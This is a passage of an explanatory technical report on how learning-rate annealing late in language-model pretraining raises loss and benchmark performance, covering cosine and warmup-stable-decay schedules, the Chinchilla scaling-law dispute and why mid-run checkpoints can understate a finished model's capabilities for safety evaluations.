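# Late-run capability gains from learning-rate annealing in language model pretraining

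## Learning rates, training schedules and checkpoints

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train one by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and a setting called the learning rate controls how large each adjustment is. In most runs they lower the learning rate towards the end, which is called annealing, and the model improves unusually fast as they do this. Its predictions get better, and so do many of its scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. A model tested just before annealing can therefore look weaker than the one the same run produces a few days or weeks later.

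### Pretraining, tokens and loss

Pretraining is the long run in which a language model processes trillions of tokens, which are short units of text. A common word is usually one token, while "unhappiness" might split into "un" and "happiness". At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually follows by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network.

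The loss measures how well this is going:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token $x_i$ based on the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A lower loss is better. Suppose a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, which average 2.30, the same loss as if the model had given every correct token 10%. Small differences in loss matter because a fall of 0.05 nats raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 5% in relative terms.

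At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, works out the loss on it and calculates the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese project that trained an 8.6-billion-weight model on batches of 512 passages, each 4,096 tokens long, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. The first phase of its pretraining ran for 3,000,000 steps and so covered 6.3 trillion tokens.

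### The learning rate

The simplest rule for a training step, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, take as their starting point, is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $\nabla L$ for the gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. Language models usually train with a more elaborate rule, most often one named AdamW, which first rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The learning rate still multiplies the result. Under AdamW, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and size moves by roughly $\eta_t$ at every step. At the peak of the LLM-jp run that was 0.0003.

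In the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) ranks the learning rate as the most important training setting. If it is too high, the loss fluctuates or rises sharply, and if it is too low, the loss falls slowly and stalls early. No single value suits a whole run, so developers set a schedule that assigns a learning rate to each step.

Nearly all schedules open with a warmup, a short rise in the learning rate from zero to its peak. Warmup helps because AdamW relies on running averages of past gradients, which are unreliable in the first steps, when there are few gradients to average. It is brief (2,000 steps in the LLM-jp run, less than 0.1% of the first phase) and has little to do with what happens late in training, which depends on how the learning rate comes down again.

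### Two ways of coming down

For years the usual answer was the cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave over the whole run. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced the curve for image classifiers and had it jump back to the peak at intervals. Developers of language models kept the curve and dropped the jumps. With warmup included, as in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the formula after the warmup is

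$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

where $T_w$ is the last step of the warmup and $T$ the last step of the run. The final value $\eta_{\min}$ is typically 10% of the peak $\eta_{\max}$.

The total length $T$ sits inside the formula, so the developer has to choose it before the run starts. A developer who later finds more data or more computing time cannot simply carry on, because the learning rate has already sunk too low for much further progress. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), this inflexibility is what brought in the warmup-stable-decay schedule, or WSD. It has three parts:

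$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & \text{for } t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\max} & \text{for } T_w < t \le T-T_d \\ \eta_{\max}\, f(t) & \text{for } T-T_d < t \le T \end{cases}$$

In the middle part, the stable phase, the learning rate stays at its peak, often for weeks or months in large runs. The last $T_d$ steps are the decay phase, also known as annealing or cooldown, in which the learning rate drops to or near zero. Nothing before the decay phase depends on $T$, so the developer can decide late when to stop. An older name for this schedule is the trapezoidal schedule. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) named it WSD in *MiniCPM* and saw the loss fall sharply in the last tenth of training.

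The function $f$ sets the shape of the descent. The plain choice is a straight line, $f(t) = (T-t)/T_d$. A second shape, "one minus square root", comes from *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024):

$$f(t) = 1-\sqrt{\frac{t-(T-T_d)}{T_d}}$$

The learning rate drops steeply at first and then flattens out. A quarter of the way through the decay phase, it is already down to half its peak, whereas linear decay would still have it at three quarters. In that paper's experiments, this shape consistently ended with a lower loss than linear decay, and Liu and colleagues chose it for LLM-jp-4. Some developers also stop the decay at a floor above zero. The formula in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets this floor as a share of the peak, so a floor of 100% means no decay.

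The table compares the schedules, leaving out warmup and giving each learning rate as a percentage of its schedule's peak.

| Share of the run completed | Cosine, ending at 10% | WSD, 20% decay, straight line | WSD, 20% decay, one minus square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 12% | 50% | 29% |
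| 95% | 11% | 25% | 13% |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A cosine schedule spreads the learning-rate decay over the run, while a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule leaves it until the end. Four fifths of the way through the run, the cosine schedule has completed about 90% of its decay and the WSD schedule has not started decaying.

Expressing learning rates as percentages of the peak slightly overstates the contrast between WSD and cosine, because WSD runs tend to use a lower peak. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, the best peak for WSD was about half the best peak for cosine. For *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, the WSD peak was set at 55% of the cosine peak. With that setting, the cosine run has the higher learning rate for the first half of training and the WSD run has the higher rate for most of the second. The WSD rate is still nearly three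 times the cosine rate 80% of the way through training.

The two routes end in much the same place. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* has the most careful comparison. With 210 million weights and a 20% decay phase, WSD matched the best cosine run almost exactly at several run lengths. With a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.26 for cosine and 46.23 for WSD with the square-root shape. In the *IMU-1* experiments, cosine and WSD with a 20% decay both finished at a training loss of 3.125 nats, against 3.188 for a run that stayed in the stable phase. (A 10% decay came out at 3.234, worse than no decay at all, so those experiments are a poor guide to how long the decay should last.)

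The evidence on how long the decay phase should be is less consistent. In the 2024 paper, the benefit of a longer decay levelled off at around 20% of the run, and a decay over only 5% of a 200,000-step run nearly matched a cosine schedule. Liu and colleagues found that longer decays kept helping over the range they tried. For their 8.6-billion-parameter model, they kept the learning rate at its peak until the last 100,000 steps of the first phase, which made up only 3.3% of that phase.

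### Raw checkpoints, decayed checkpoints and branches

During a run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. A checkpoint is raw if it was saved before the learning rate began to fall, and decayed if it was saved after the rate reached its final value. Under WSD, every checkpoint from the stable phase is raw. Under cosine, a checkpoint from the middle of the run is neither, because it has already been through part of the decay. Comparing the scores of two checkpoints from the same cosine run therefore mixes the effect of training on more text with the effect of a lower learning rate.

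WSD offers a way to separate them. Developers copy the run from a raw checkpoint and lower the learning rate only on the copy. This copy, called a decay branch, ends in a decayed checkpoint close to what the whole run would have produced had it stopped there, while the main run continues from the raw checkpoint at full learning rate. Liu and colleagues made branches that finished at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and the last produced the phase's final model. Each branch took about 210 billion tokens, so the two earlier ones added about 7% to the phase's training. Continuing the main run from a decayed checkpoint would avoid this extra training, but developers would have to raise the learning rate again, which makes the loss jump and recover only slowly.

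Pretraining, including the decay phase, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had little training in answering requests. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, and training strengthens those that score well. A raw checkpoint taken before decay must therefore go through both the decay phase and post-training to become the model that the public uses.

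### Why developers test before the end

Developers test raw checkpoints because a large run is expensive and they want to know early whether it is going well. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives scores for 54 checkpoints from a single run, between 0.04 and 4.19 trillion tokens, or roughly one every 78 billion tokens. To make this many tests practical, the developers used small fixed samples of each benchmark. Uneven progress on these tests was one reason they changed the data in the next stage of training. Tests of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to run on base models, which handle the required formats badly. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving a base model the opening steps of another model's attempt and letting it continue.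 On a benchmark of real software faults, their own model's success rate rose from 10% to 27% within one stage of pretraining. That stage introduced records of agents at work and longer training passages, so the learning rate does not explain the jump, but the result does show that an ability can grow quickly before post-training.

The other reason is safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capability evaluations among the main tools of risk management, where they test for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A model with such abilities is a hazard even before its release, because staff and automated systems inside the company already work with it. The risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities, according to *Pacing model development in an era of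 cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI's August 2026 statement explaining a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. An early warning leaves time to tighten security or prepare safeguards, and some AI companies' safety policies specify when evaluations are due.

An early warning from a mid-training test is useful only if the score is roughly right. A low score on a checkpoint taken before the learning rate decays could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the decay phase has yet to bring it out. Evaluators need to know how much of a run's gain comes late, and how far a mid-run score understates the finished model's ability, to tell which is true and to decide when to test. Outsiders know little about how most leading models are trained, so the best evidence comes from developers who publish their schedules and checkpoints.

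## Chinchilla and EvoLM: unfinished runs compared with finished runs of the same length

In 2022 a team at DeepMind pointed out that the loss partway through a long training run is higher than the final loss of a finished run of that length, because the long run's learning rate has not yet come down. A run of 130 billion tokens therefore can't accurately replace separate runs of 20 billion and 50 billion, even though it passes both lengths. The team thought that using these mid-run losses had distorted an influential scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on, and the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

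### The 2020 law and the Chinchilla objection

The law came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, most of them on the same schedule of 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens, with a 3,000-step warmup and a cosine decay to zero. They used the loss curves to work out how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

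"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" tested many learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters and found the choice mostly irrelevant, as long as the learning rates added up to enough over the run and ended near zero. The tests did not decay the rate all the way to zero, because doing so tended to give "a fixed improvement close to the end of training". The paper thus noted the late gain but treated it as about the same for every run.

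Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. On a cosine schedule planned for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate at 20 billion is still about 94% of its peak. A run planned for 20 billion tokens would have lowered the rate by then and reached a lower loss. The loss measured partway through the longer run therefore makes short training look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this helped lead the 2020 law to favour larger models over more text.

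The Chinchilla paper does not spell out every step of that argument, but the missing steps are probably these. At small compute budgets the best runs are short, and an unfinished schedule hurts short runs most, so the apparent best choice shifts towards a smaller model trained on more text. At larger budgets the readings come from later in the schedule, so the distortion fades and the apparent best model size approaches the true one. The best model size therefore seems to grow faster with compute than it really does.

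The Chinchilla paper's evidence on schedule length comes from an experiment in its appendix. The experiment kept the number of training steps fixed and varied only the length of the cosine, from the same number of steps to five times as many. It was then repeated with a different number of training steps. The cosine formula gives the learning rate at which each run stopped. The calculation here leaves out warmup and has the cosine end at 10% of the peak learning rate, as in the paper.

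| Length of the cosine, relative to the run | Learning rate when training stopped, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.25 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 5 | 91% |

Performance dropped clearly when the cosine schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run. The appendix plots this drop but doesn't state its size. In a related check, it made little difference whether the learning rate fell tenfold or to zero, but a fivefold reduction was clearly worse.

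Their main analysis supports the same conclusion. For each model size, they trained four runs whose schedules differed in length by up to a factor of 16, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. That run was always in the last 15% of its schedule.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a wide range of benchmarks, it beat Gopher, which had used the same compute to train 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The new law had led to a better model, but Chinchilla's success could not show why the old law was wrong.

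### Porian's reply

The cosine-length experiment shows that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes how the best model size grows with compute. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The raw data behind the 2020 law is not public, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so they rebuilt the 2020 experiment with more than 900 training runs, models with 5 million to 901 million weights, and two collections of web text.

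Both laws have the form

$$N^{*}(C) \propto C^{a}$$

where $C$ is the compute budget and $N^{*}$ the model size that gives the lowest loss for it. The 2022 law has $a = 0.5$. The 2020 paper has 0.88 in its raw form and 0.73 after a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues began with the 2020 setup and changed one thing after another. In the table, each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

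| Setup | $a$ on OpenWebText2 | $a$ on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Fit a cosine decay to the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The largest change came from counting the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. The 2020 paper left it out, which omitted about 10% of the weights in the largest models and roughly 90% in the smallest. The next change came from warmup, which lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size. The smallest models were therefore still warming up when they should have been finishing training, and they needed more text than was ideal to complete warmup.

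Porian and colleagues rejected the idea that unfinished decay explained the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws. Matching the decay to each run's length, the remedy the Chinchilla paper implied, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and their final setup matched the 2022 law with no decay at all. The best run at each of their compute budgets used at most 10 billion tokens, by which point the 2020 schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Nearly all the measurements therefore came from before any real decay, so a mixture of decayed and undecayed measurements could not have bent the curve.

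This reply has limits. Porian and colleagues' experiments were about as large as those of 2020 but much smaller than those of 2022, and the share credited to each change may depend on the order in which they made them. The claim they were testing is also ambiguous. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the "learning rate schedule", which could include warmup, and warmup did turn out to matter. Porian and colleagues took the phrase to mean decay because the cosine-length experiment varied only that part of the schedule and later papers had read it the same way.

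### Errors in level and errors in trend

The dispute is easier to follow with two kinds of error kept apart. Write the mid-run reading as

$$L_{\text{mid}} = L_{\text{finished}} + g$$

where $L_{\text{finished}}$ is the loss of a completed run on the same number of tokens and $g$ is the gain still to come from decay. If $g$ is about the same for every run in a comparison, the readings have a level bias: they are all too high, but their order and the distances between them are right. If $g$ changes with model size, text or compute, they have a trend bias, and a line drawn through them has the wrong slope.

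Suppose model A has a loss of 2.60 nats mid-run and model B has a loss of 2.50. B's lead of 0.10 will stay the same if learning-rate decay lowers both losses by 0.06, but it will grow to 0.14 if decay lowers A's loss by 0.06 and B's by 0.10.

Porian and colleagues found both patterns in the same experiments. Keeping the learning rate constant instead of decaying it hardly changed which model size was best for a given compute budget, which suggests that skipping the decay raised the losses of the competing sizes by similar amounts. But the benefit of decay grew with compute, and the loss seemed to fall faster with compute when they used it. The constant-rate runs therefore gave inaccurate estimates of the loss a model would reach with decay.

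*ZEMA* (2026) compares two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, on a cosine schedule of 3.2 billion tokens. The paper warns that its results at 0.4 billion tokens are not what a run ending there would give, but treats the comparison between the optimizers as fair because they share a schedule. The comparison is fair for that checkpoint, but the same ranking holds for finished runs only if decay does not help one optimizer much more than the other.

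Evaluators usually need to know a model's level of capability, for example to predict whether the finished model will cross a threshold. Ranking its checkpoints correctly does little to help them if every checkpoint's score is too low.

Some evidence does seem to favour mid-run readings. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data on 485 models and found that including checkpoints from unfinished training made predictions substantially more accurate. They could generally estimate a model's final loss from about a third of the way through training. But the best typical error was 4% of the loss, or 0.1 nats at a loss of 2.5, which is large enough to hide the whole effect of learning-rate decay in many runs. They also tested the predictions on checkpoints from the later part of a run, not only on the finished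 model, so predictions and targets shared some of the same bias. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, found that using mid-training checkpoints sometimes gave more stable fits, close to the 2022 Chinchilla law, but not reliably. A more direct remedy is to include the learning rate in the formula, as *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) does.

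### EvoLM: the same comparison on benchmark scores

These results all concern loss, and a finished schedule may matter more for benchmark scores. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* states that a constant learning rate can find the best ratio of text to model size, but that a decay phase is needed to estimate performance properly, particularly on practical tasks.

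*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) directly compared checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, taken from a 160-billion-token run of a model with a billion weights, with separate runs planned for 20 billion and 40 billion tokens. All the runs used a cosine schedule that ended at 10% of the peak learning rate. The long run's schedule was eight times too long for the first checkpoint and four times too long for the second, far beyond the 25% excess at which the Chinchilla experiment found clear harm. By the cosine formula, the learning rate was still about 97% of its peak at 20 billion tokens and about 87% at 40 billion, so both were close to raw checkpoints.

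The general score is an average over six multiple-choice benchmarks of language, common sense and school science. For mathematics, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 100,000 examples, then tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured how often a single answer was correct and how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. All the scores are percentages.

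| Model | General benchmarks | MATH Level 1, single answer | MATH Level 1, any of 16 | MATH Level 2, single answer | MATH Level 2, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, finished run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

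The finished run scores higher in all ten comparisons. On the general benchmarks its lead is only about a third of a point, whereas doubling the training text from 20 billion to 40 billion tokens added 3 points. The differences are much larger on MATH. With 16 attempts at each Level 1 problem, the finished 40-billion-token model solved 17.96% of the problems and the unfinished run's checkpoint solved 9.38%.

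The MATH figures are too rough for estimating the gap, though. Single-answer scores are all below 4%, and the table includes no margins of error. The unfinished run's 16-attempt score was also lower at 40 billion tokens than at 20 billion, even though its general score rose by 3 points. Noise could explain the drop, as could the way these checkpoints respond to fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the checkpoints being taken before the learning rate had decayed and before "data repetition". The second reason is hard to reconcile with their description of the training. Their settings specify a single pass through the data, and the corpus holds about 1.3 trillion tokens, so a run of 20 billion or 40 billion tokens did not need to repeat any.

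Warmup is a more likely second cause, alongside the missing decay. It took up the first 10% of each run, which is 16 billion tokens in the long run but only 2 billion and 4 billion in the short ones. The long run's checkpoint at 20 billion tokens had therefore spent four fifths of its training warming up. Porian and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the 2020 experiments, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the missing decay in the *EvoLM* scores. Decay branches avoid the problem because branches of different lengths share one warmup and one stable phase, as Liu and colleagues point out for LLM-jp-4.

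### A fixed correction for diffusion language models

A simple correction will fix mid-run readings if they have only a level bias and its size is known. The clearest case so far is in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025). Most language models write one token after another, but a diffusion language model starts with a passage of masked or random tokens and turns it into text over several passes. The researchers needed 510 training runs to find scaling laws for such models, and they wanted to know whether they could skip the decay phase and so get results for many training lengths from each run.

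They tested this on models with 25 million and 85 million weights. First they held the amount of text fixed and tried a range of batch sizes and learning rates, with and without a decay to zero over the last 20% of the run. The best settings were nearly the same either way. Then they compared decayed and undecayed losses at different points along a single run, and the two curves had the same shape. Decay improved the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.138 percentage points:

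$$L_{\text{finished}} \approx 0.9755 \times L_{\text{mid}}$$

Annealing lowers the loss by a constant percentage, about 2.5%, so the absolute gain shrinks as the model improves. A mid-run loss of 3.00 becomes 2.93, and a loss of 2.00 becomes 1.95. Multiplying every loss by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so von Rütte and colleagues judged it safe to fit their scaling laws without learning-rate decay and apply the correction afterwards.

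They found that the factor also held for models with 3 billion and 10 billion weights, but this evidence is less direct because they did not train undecayed versions of those models to the end. Instead, they estimated the undecayed losses by extending the curve from the steps just before the decay began. The factor applies to a WSD schedule with a 20% decay, and would overcorrect a checkpoint from late in a cosine schedule.

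It is less clear whether something similar works for ordinary language models. In the *IMU-1* experiments, which used a conventional model, a 20% decay lowered the loss by a similar amount, 2.0%. But in Porian and colleagues' experiments, which also used conventional models, the benefit of decay grew with compute. Their choice of learning rate may explain part of that growth. They used a peak rate of 0.003 for every model in the decay comparison, while their later tuning favoured 0.013 for the smallest model and 0.0024 for the largest. A rate that is too low for small models and too high for large ones would make decay more beneficial as models grow. von Rütte and colleagues, by contrast, tuned the learning rate before making their comparison.

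The 2.45% is also specific to its measure, an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text, which stands in for the loss because diffusion models cannot easily compute it exactly. It does not correct benchmark scores, and the *EvoLM* results suggest that no single factor could correct them all. At 40 billion tokens, the same checkpoint fell short of the finished run's score by less than 1% on the general benchmarks and by almost half on Level 1 of MATH with 16 attempts.

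## MiniCPM: a sharp fall in loss in the last tenth of training

Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a cosine schedule works best when its length matches the length of training. In 2024, while developing a family of small language models called MiniCPM, Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest looked into why. They trained a model with 36 million weights on 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight, using cosine schedules that were shorter than, equal to or longer than the training run. The schedule that matched the training length always gave the lowest loss.

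The MiniCPM team suspected two reasons why a cosine schedule works best when it matches the length of training. It keeps the learning rate high for longer than a cosine that ends early, which may help the model reach a better region of possible weights. It also finishes its decay by the end of training, which a longer cosine does not. This reasoning led the team to the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which has separate phases for the high rate and the decay.

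### The decay on a 36-million-weight model

At the constant rate, the small model's loss soon began to fall slowly and stayed above that of the matching cosine run. Once the rate began to drop, the loss fell fast and ended level with the cosine run or below it. Hu and colleagues then returned to the checkpoint from before the decay, trained it further at the peak rate and lowered the rate later. This second decay reached the loss of a cosine run of the same longer length. The timing of the fall therefore depended on when they lowered the rate, not on the model reaching a particular stage of learning.

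They also varied the length of the decay, starting from raw checkpoints at 40, 60 and 80 tokens per weight. Each time, a decay over 10% of the run's tokens was enough for the best result, and 2.5% was too short. At 80 tokens per weight, the whole run covers about 2.9 billion tokens, so the 10% decay took roughly 290 million tokens and the 2.5% decay roughly 72 million.

Short decays reduced the compute needed to measure loss after a completed decay at many training lengths, as the Chinchilla objection required. Hu and colleagues trained six models, with 40 million to 2 billion weights, and took six decayed checkpoints from each. Cosine schedules would have needed 36 separate runs. Their fitted scaling law put the best amount of text at 192 tokens per weight on average, against about 20 in the Chinchilla paper. They thought the older model configuration in the Chinchilla experiments might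 explain part of the gap. Completing the decay removes one source of error from a scaling law, but two teams that both do it can still get very different estimates.

### Smaller steps, faster progress

Hu and colleagues tracked the largest change to any single weight in each weight matrix of the 2.4-billion-weight MiniCPM model. These changes rose and fell with the learning rate. The loss barely improved during the stable phase, when the weights moved a lot, then fell faster as the weight changes shrank in the decay phase.

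The decay phase of this run also introduced new data, including examples of good responses to instructions, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. The new data may have caused some of the faster fall in loss, but it is unlikely to have caused the smaller weight changes, which followed the learning rate throughout the network.

A second measurement, on a model with 200 million weights, compared the gradients at consecutive steps. Once the learning rate began to decay, these gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, so the small steps tended to add up. The river-valley account of training may explain why this lowers the loss so quickly.

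### Larger models and benchmark scores

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* is a better test of the schedule because the data mixture stayed the same throughout training. With a 20% decay, its 210-million-parameter model matched cosine, and its loss fell sharply on both the training text and held-out text. The late gain was therefore more than a closer fit to the last batches the model had seen.

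With a 124-million-weight model, WSD overtook cosine when the decay took up somewhere between 10% and 20% of the run, and much longer decays added little. On the 200,000-step run, a 5% decay nearly matched cosine. That decay lasted 10,000 steps and covered about a billion tokens. The researchers concluded that a decay needs a sufficient number of steps, so it can take up a smaller share of a longer run. WSD also matched cosine with an 8-billion-weight model, but that run covered only 12 billion tokens.

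Benchmark scores responded less evenly than the loss. The authors trained a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, started the decay at 80 billion and tested the model throughout. As the decay began, scores turned upward on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, showed no clear benefit. The appendix gives these three as examples and does not list which of the other five benchmarks benefited.

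Some of the unevenness may be noise. To save time, the evaluation used only 1,000 questions from each of the larger benchmarks, and on 1,000 questions a score near 36%, like the model's on OpenBookQA, has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The upturn on MMLU also calls for caution, because the model finished at 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The longer run, on 460 billion tokens, gives the most direct evidence of how decay length affects benchmark scores. Linear decays over 5%, 10% and 20% of training gave average scores of 47.84, 47.98 and 47.92. A decay of about 23 billion tokens did about as well as one of 92 billion.

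A slightly lower loss did not reliably mean a higher score either. In the smaller models, a cosine schedule that ended at zero reached a lower loss than one that ended at 10% of the peak learning rate. In the billion-parameter model at 100 billion tokens, the schedule that ended at zero had the lower average score, 45.88 against 46.26. At 460 billion tokens it scored 48.03, slightly above every WSD variant.

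### How long the decay should last

Later work does not agree on a best length. The *IMU-1* experiments with a 70-million-weight model favour 20% over both shorter and longer decays:

| Schedule | Final training loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| WSD, no decay | 3.188 |
| WSD, 10% decay | 3.234 |
| WSD, 20% decay | 3.125 |
| WSD, 30% decay | 3.172 |

According to *IMU-1*, a 10% decay leaves the model undertrained and a 30% decay may overshoot. But the run with a 10% decay follows the same schedule as the run with no decay for its first nine tenths, so undertraining does not explain why it finished worse than that run. The five figures are also all multiples of 1/64, so the exact tie between cosine and the 20% decay could hide a small difference. That is the spacing between neighbouring values of this size in bfloat16, the low-precision number format the project used for training.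 Rounding is too small to explain the poor result at 10%, but ordinary variation between runs or batches might.

Other experiments point to much longer decays. Many earlier comparisons used a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of its peak learning rate as the baseline. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) used a stronger baseline, which decays linearly from the peak to zero over the whole run after warmup. They trained models with 610 million weights on 80 tokens per weight and tuned the peak separately for each schedule. WSD with a 22.5% decay beat a schedule that ended at 10% of its peak, as in the earlier work. But the full-length linear decay reached a loss about 0.84% lower than WSD's, or roughly 0.02 nats at a loss of 2.5.

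*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested learning-rate decays lasting from 20% to 100% of the run on a model with 600 million weights, trained on 11.3 billion tokens. The optimizer fixes the size of each step relative to the size of the weight matrix it changes, so the peak learning rates are not comparable with those of AdamW runs.

| Peak rate | Decay length with the lowest loss | Shortest decay within 0.01 nats of the lowest loss |
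|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.012 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.016 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.020 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.024 | 100% | 80% |

The middle column is noisy because each setting had only one run and the long decays ended with similar losses. The last column is steadier and shows that higher peak learning rates and longer training both needed longer decays. At a peak of 0.012, the shortest competitive decay grew from 40% of the run at 20 tokens per weight to 60% at 50 and 100. This contradicts the 2024 finding that the decay's share can shrink as runs get longer, and none of these results supports a decay as short as 10%.

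The peak learning rate probably accounts for part of the disagreement. Bergsma and colleagues give final losses for a constant rate and for a full-length linear decay at the same six peaks, for 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight:

| Peak learning rate | Constant rate | Straight line to zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 2.739 | 2.714 | 0.025 |
| 0.00051 | 2.711 | 2.633 | 0.078 |
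| 0.0010 | 2.722 | 2.590 | 0.132 |
| 0.0020 | 2.768 | 2.573 | 0.195 |
| 0.0040 | 2.850 | 2.571 | 0.279 |
| 0.0081 | 3.035 | 2.605 | 0.430 |

Decay is worth seventeen times as much at the highest peak as at the lowest. The order of the runs changes as well. Without decay, the model with the highest peak is 0.296 nats worse than the model with the lowest, and with decay it is 0.109 nats better. In the terms used for the Chinchilla dispute, this is a trend bias, and a severe one. Raw losses can rank two runs the wrong way round if their peak learning rates differ. (The decayed models are separate full-length runs rather than decay branches of the constant ones, so the differences are not the exact gains a late decay would bring.)

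A comparison of decay lengths at a single peak learning rate therefore tends to favour whichever length suits that peak. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) gives theoretical support, proving for a much simpler problem than language modelling that the best WSD decay covers the whole run when the peak is optimal. It also cites a measurement on language models in which the best peak for a full-length decay was about twice that for a 20% decay.

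Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2024 experiments also varied the peak learning rate and still showed little benefit from decaying for more than 20% of training. The best decay length may also depend on what the model has to learn. In the mathematical model of *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), a late decay works best for hard tasks and an early one for easy tasks. The paper suggests that this principle may extend to language models but doesn't show that it does.

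Developers also have practical reasons to keep the decay short. If the decay spans 60% of the run, they must fix the end date before the halfway point, and every decay branch takes a lot of compute. In a trial of 500,000 steps, Liu and colleagues found that long decays beat cosine on both loss and benchmark scores, and that the length of the decay mattered far more than whether the rate ended at zero or slightly above it. They still gave the decay only a small share of their main run. Luo and colleagues accepted these drawbacks and used 960 billion of their final model's 1.4 trillion tokens for one long linear decay.

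### The shape of the decay

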